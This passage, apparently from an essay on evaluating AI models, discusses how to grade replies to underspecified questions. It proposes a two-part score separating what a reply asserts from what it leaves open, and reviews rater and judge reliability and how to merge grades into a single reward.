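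The wording of the answers gave users little warning of errors. Three-quarters of the wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong more often than unhedged ones (64.0% against 40.2%), but the models hedged too rarely for this to help much. Someone who saw one right and one wrong answer, picked the more hedged one as wrong, and tossed a coin if they were equally hedged would be right 56% of the time. Wrong answers to incomplete questions contained hedges about as often as wrong answers to full ones (27.3% against 22.3%, a difference that could be due to chance). Only 27 of the 471 answers to incomplete questions named the referent the model had assumed or mentioned that something was missing.

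The study's most important lesson for graders, which came from an audit of its own labels, is that raters can agree closely while making the same mistake. Two of the researchers had scored the replies as correct, incorrect or abstained, under rules that counted a reply as abstained if it only asked for clarification. They agreed on 92.5% of the 120 factual replies that both of them scored. Their kappa, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance and has a maximum of 1, was a high 0.853. But both had been marking requests for clarification as incorrect, including all 19 in the shared sample.

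Sadi's team then used an AI system to help review 468 replies that contained the language of clarification or refusal, and changed 247 labels to "abstained". The only other abstentions in the final results were four empty replies that had reached the length limit. Of the 247, 238 were replies to incomplete questions. Counting all 238 as errors would have raised the error rate for those questions from 52% to 68%. An earlier release of the study reported figures based on the uncorrected labels.

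This supports the third premise, because putting clarifying questions and false answers under one label would have changed the main result by 16 points. It also casts doubt on the fourth, because the raters had a suitable label and agreed with each other but still didn't use it.

Language-model judges can make a similar mistake. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) compared a judge's marks with human marks for GPT-4o's answers to questions about statutes. The marks agreed on 88.3% of the answers. In 10.8% of cases the judge rejected an answer that people accepted, and in 0.9% it accepted an answer that people rejected. Some of the answers the judge rejected were consistent with the facts but underspecified. With separate entries for what an answer asserts and what it leaves open, the judge and the people could have agreed that such an answer was true and that it left something open.

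A longer list of labels would solve part of the problem, but one reply can both answer and ask, as in "It was Holloway in the 1967 film. Is that the one you mean?" A grader who must choose a single label will lose the answer or the question. A finer numerical scale doesn't help either. Of the ten benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues examined in 2025, only WildBench did not grade answers as simply right or wrong, and they warn that its ten-point scale may still rank "I don't know" below a fair answer that contains invented facts.

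### A precedent from 2021

In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) scored each reply separately for truth and informativeness. Their 817 questions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, invite answers based on common misconceptions. They call a reply truthful if it asserts nothing false, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty raised by the question. They gave each reply one of 13 truth labels and one of 12 informativeness labels, each with a fixed score from 0 to 1. "I have no comment" scores 1 for truth but only 0.1 for informativeness on the mirror question.

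Scoring informativeness as well as truthfulness revealed a difference between two models that were about equally truthful. The smallest version of a model called UnifiedQA was truthful 58.0% of the time, and GPT-3, with a prompt that encouraged it to be truthful, was truthful 58.1% of the time. But only 8.0% of UnifiedQA's replies were both truthful and informative, compared with 21.4% of GPT-3's. A person who answered a sample of the questions with internet access was truthful 94% of the time, and both truthful and informative 87% of the time.

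TruthfulQA scores truth and informativeness separately, but both scores concern what a reply asserts, so it is not a precedent for scoring the questions a reply leaves open. It has no label for a clarifying question. A grader might have to use "no truth value", which scores 0.5 for truth, and "sidestep", which scores 0.2 for informativeness.

One detail does come close to scoring what a reply leaves open. "I have no comment" scores 0.1 for informativeness if the question has an answer, but 1 if nobody can answer it, such as who won the 2032 presidential election. Lin and colleagues did not try to find out whether the model itself could answer, because they thought it would be hard to decide systematically what a model knows. Asking the model the fully specified question several times, as Tang's team did, now gives a rough estimate of whether it can answer.

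### A two-part score

The following scheme is original, and nobody has yet tested it. The first part records whether what a reply asserts is true and how much it rules out. The second records what is still open in the user's request after she has read the reply. To choose the second label, a grader works through these tests in order and stops at the first that applies:

1. Nothing is open if the reply, added to what the user knows, settles her request.
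2. What is open is the assistant's to settle if the reply asks something that the assistant could have answered from its own knowledge or from the conversation.
3. It is idle if the reply asks something whose answer would not help the assistant settle her request.
4. It is the user's to settle if the reply asks something that she can answer.
5. For any other reply, it is the assistant's to settle if the assistant had information that would have settled her request. Otherwise it is nobody's to settle.

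Two of these tests are easy to write in the four-point model. Let R be the request, u the user's state, a the assistant's state and p the set of points compatible with what the reply asserts. The reply leaves nothing open if u ∩ p ∈ R. The assistant had enough information to settle the request for the user if a ∩ u ∈ R.

The table applies the scheme to the request about the snake. As before, the assistant knows both casts, so a = {w67, w16}. The user watched the 2016 film but has not told the assistant, so u = {w16, v16}.

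| Reply | True? | Points ruled out | What is still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer ("Sterling Holloway") | no | 2 of 4 | nothing |
| Clarifying question | yes, trivially | 0 of 4 | which film: the user's to settle |
| Answer for every reading | yes | 2 of 4 | nothing |
| "Or" answer | yes | 0 of 4 | which actor: the assistant's to settle |
| "Might" answer | yes | 0 of 4 | which actor: the assistant's to settle |

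After the bare answer, the only point left for the user is v16, in the world where the actors have swapped films. She thinks her question is settled, but she has the wrong actor. The answer for every reading leaves her at w16, with the right actor. These two replies rule out the same number of points and leave nothing open, so they differ only in the truth column. The clarifying question and the "or" answer have the same entries for truth and points ruled out, so they differ only in the last column.

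The "or" and "might" answers have identical entries. If a third actor were possible, only the "or" answer would rule that person out. Even then, "It might have been Holloway" and "It might have been Johansson" would get the same entries, although only the second points this user towards the right name. To separate them, the scheme needs a third entry for attentive content, the possibilities that a reply draws attention to.

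The scheme describes only the reply, so if the user had watched the 1967 film, the bare answer would be true and would get the same entries as the answer for every reading, even though the assistant had guessed. A test can catch the guess only if it includes users who mean each film.

The scheme also requires more preparation than a right-or-wrong test. The test's makers must list the readings and their answers, decide which reading the user has in mind and what else she knows, and find out what the assistant knows. A SimpleQA judge gets only a question, a reference answer and a reply, so it could not apply the second part of the scheme.

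### Can graders apply the labels?

Nobody appears to have measured how reliably people or models apply labels like those in the second part. Studies of similar tasks suggest that a few broad labels would work better than many narrow ones.

*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) examined how models respond when users disagree with them. Its hardest label had four options for what became of a model's original claim. Two experts who labeled the same 100 replies reached a kappa of only 0.54, and a language-model judge's agreement with one of them was about the same (0.52). Where the two experts agreed, the judge matched them 44.9% of the time. Merging the four options into two (claim kept or dropped) raised this to 85.2%. Similarly, *CQA-Eval* (2025), on grading medical answers, reports that a "partially agree" option made ratings more variable without adding anything useful.

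The second part of the score has five labels, so it may need similar treatment. A grader could merge them into two, according to whether the reply left open something it should not have. Only "assistant's to settle" and "idle" would count as faults. Developers could still use the five labels to find out what went wrong.

Results for language-model judges are mixed:

- *What Users Leave Unsaid* (2026) had four judges from OpenAI and Google score 250 replies to underspecified questions about images. Their agreement was high, at 0.867 on a scale where 1 is perfect. People who reviewed one judge's marks mostly found them appropriate, but some errors came from matching keywords. That habit would be a problem with the "or" answer, which contains the right name.
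- In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (2026), a judge and a person agreed on whether a model had abstained in 84 of 100 replies to unanswerable questions. In ten of the other 16, the judge saw an abstention where the person did not.
- *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found that most judges of the time marked answers down for expressing uncertainty, even when the answers were correct. Newer judges may not do this, but it is worth checking.

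High agreement would not by itself show that the labels were right. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability* (2026), nine people's ratings of model replies had an average correlation of 0.967. The paper reasonably concludes that inconsistency among the raters is unlikely to explain large disagreements between them and a judge. But Sadi's raters also agreed closely, and they were wrong about every clarifying question in their shared sample. Their kappa was only 0.498 when they first rated how hedged the replies were. After rereading the definitions, they rated hedging again and agreed perfectly, which shows that they had come to share an interpretation but not that it was right.

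Two simple checks would help. One is to mix in replies whose correct labels are known, including some that only ask for clarification. The other, which Sadi and colleagues recommend, is to compare how often each label occurs with how often the rules suggest it should. If hundreds of replies ask for clarification and almost none carry the label meant for them, something has gone wrong with the labelling.

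Freely worded questions may also be hard to match. *A Survey of QUD Models for Discourse Processing* (Fu, 2025) reviews research on "questions under discussion", which treats the sentences of a text as answers to unstated questions. In one project, annotators wrote down the question they thought each sentence answered. Judges considered 41.8% of the questions from different annotators highly similar, but 40.7% differed in meaning. When two trained annotators in another project arranged such questions into a hierarchy, their agreement averaged a kappa of 0.52.

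Grading a clarifying question should be easier, because the question is already written out and the grader only has to classify it. For an "or" answer, the grader has to work out what is still open, but the user's request supplies the question. Fu suggests letting annotators write questions freely and then sorting them into a fixed set of templates. A test's list of readings could serve the same purpose as the templates. For example, "Was it the cartoon?" and "Which year was it?" are worded differently, but both separate the 1967 film from the 2016 one.

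A judge might also misunderstand which part of a reply matters. Linguists say that the main point of a sentence is "at issue" and that an aside is not. In "The librarian, who likes pasta, is famous", the librarian's fame is at issue and the liking for pasta is not. In *Hey, wait a minute*, Kim and Misra (2025) tested ten small models on 300 sentences of this form. Each model wrote replies to "The librarian likes pasta" and, separately, to "The librarian is famous". Kim and Misra then measured the probability that model assigned to each reply after the full sentence.

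The models favored replies to the main point. The preference was weaker for "The librarian likes pasta and is famous", where both halves are at issue, so the main point's position at the end of the sentence doesn't fully explain it. Starting the reply with "Hey, wait a minute", which people use to respond to an aside, also weakened the preference. So even small models are sensitive to what is at issue, at least in this one kind of sentence. This doesn't show that they can judge what a reply leaves open. A judge that attended only to the main point could even do worse, because assistants often put the assumed reading in an aside, as in "The snake, at least in the 1967 film, was Sterling Holloway."

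### Rewarding an assistant that always asks

A clarifying question asserts nothing false, so an assistant that replied to every request with one would have a perfect record for truth. Lin and colleagues point out that a model that always says "No comment" is likewise perfectly truthful by TruthfulQA's definition, which is why they also measure informativeness.

Graders can avoid rewarding an assistant for always asking questions by never reporting truth alone. They can calculate the error rate only for replies that assert something and report the number of such replies alongside it, as Sadi's team does. They can also include clear requests in the test. If the user has already named the 2016 film, an assistant that asks "Which film do you mean?" leaves open a question it should have settled from the conversation. If a test pairs every ambiguous request with a clear version, an assistant that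 always asks will be at fault at least half the time.

### One number for training

Developers can grade the two parts separately, then merge the grades into the single reward needed for reinforcement learning or the single ranking needed for a leaderboard. A 2026 experiment by Kalai and colleagues shows why the order of grading and merging matters.

Four models answered the SimpleQA questions with and without a safeguard. With the safeguard, a model answered each question twice, checked whether its two answers were consistent, and abstained if they were not. The table shows the effect on accuracy and on a score that subtracts one point for each wrong answer. The shares of wrong answers are calculated from the other two columns.

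| Model | Correct | Wrong | Score with a one-point penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% → 61% | 28% → 9% | 0.43 → 0.52 |
| GPT-5 | 49% → 42% | 44% → 14% | 0.05 → 0.28 |
| Grok 4 | 49% → 36% | 47% → 15% | 0.02 → 0.21 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% → 34% | 30% → 20% | 0.07 → 0.14 |

The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy but raised every model's score when wrong answers were penalized. For Gemini 3 Pro, it is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half a point. Readers can work this out for any penalty from separate counts of right and wrong answers, but not from accuracy alone.

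The two-part score can also be combined into a single number, but adding points works better than multiplying. Lin and colleagues report, among other figures, the product of truth and informativeness. A clarifying question rules out nothing, so multiplying the two entries in the first part would give it zero, the same as a false answer. A grader could instead give, for example, 1 point to a true reply that leaves nothing open, 0.8 to a question that is the user's to settle (because she has to take another turn to answer it), 0 to other true replies and −1 to a false one.

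Suppose six in ten users mean the 1967 film. A bare answer about that film then averages 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 points, a clarifying question scores 0.8, and an answer for every reading scores 1. An answer hedged with "or" or "might" scores 0. With these weights, an assistant choosing between guessing and asking should guess only if it is more than 90% sure which film the user means. The answer for every reading scores highest partly because there is no penalty for length, and a request with forty readings would need such a penalty.

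These weights are arbitrary, and the right ones depend on the situation. Kalai and colleagues recommend stating the scoring rule in the prompt so that a model can adjust to it. They acknowledge that real users rarely say how much a mistake would matter to them. Developers would still have to choose weights for ordinary conversations, but separate records would let them change the weights later without regrading every reply.

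### Testing the whole conversation instead

Graders could skip the labels and let a simulated user continue the conversation, as Ta's and Dutta's teams did. If the assistant reaches the right answer in a reasonable number of turns, what its first reply left open may not seem to matter.

This is probably the better test for choosing between finished assistants, because it measures what users want. But the result depends on how the simulated user behaves. After "It was Holloway or Johansson", a persistent simulated user would ask which actor was in the 2016 film and get the right answer, so the "or" answer would only make the conversation one turn longer. A real user might give up or pick a name at random.

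Success rates also don't show developers what to fix. Suppose two assistants each need an extra turn before giving the right answer. The first asked which film the user meant. The second asked whether she wanted a full sentence, and she happened to mention the film in her reply. Their success rates and turn counts would be the same, but only the second assistant needs to learn to ask a better question.
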